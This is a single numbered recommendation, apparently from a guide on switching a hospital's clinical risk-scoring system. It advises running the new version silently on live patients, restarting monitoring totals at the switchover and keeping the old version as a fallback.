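7. **Run the new version silently before relying on it.** Converted old records may differ from the ones that staff create in the new system, so the hospital should calculate new risks on live patients for a while without showing them to doctors. It should restart its monitoring totals on the day of the switch and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.
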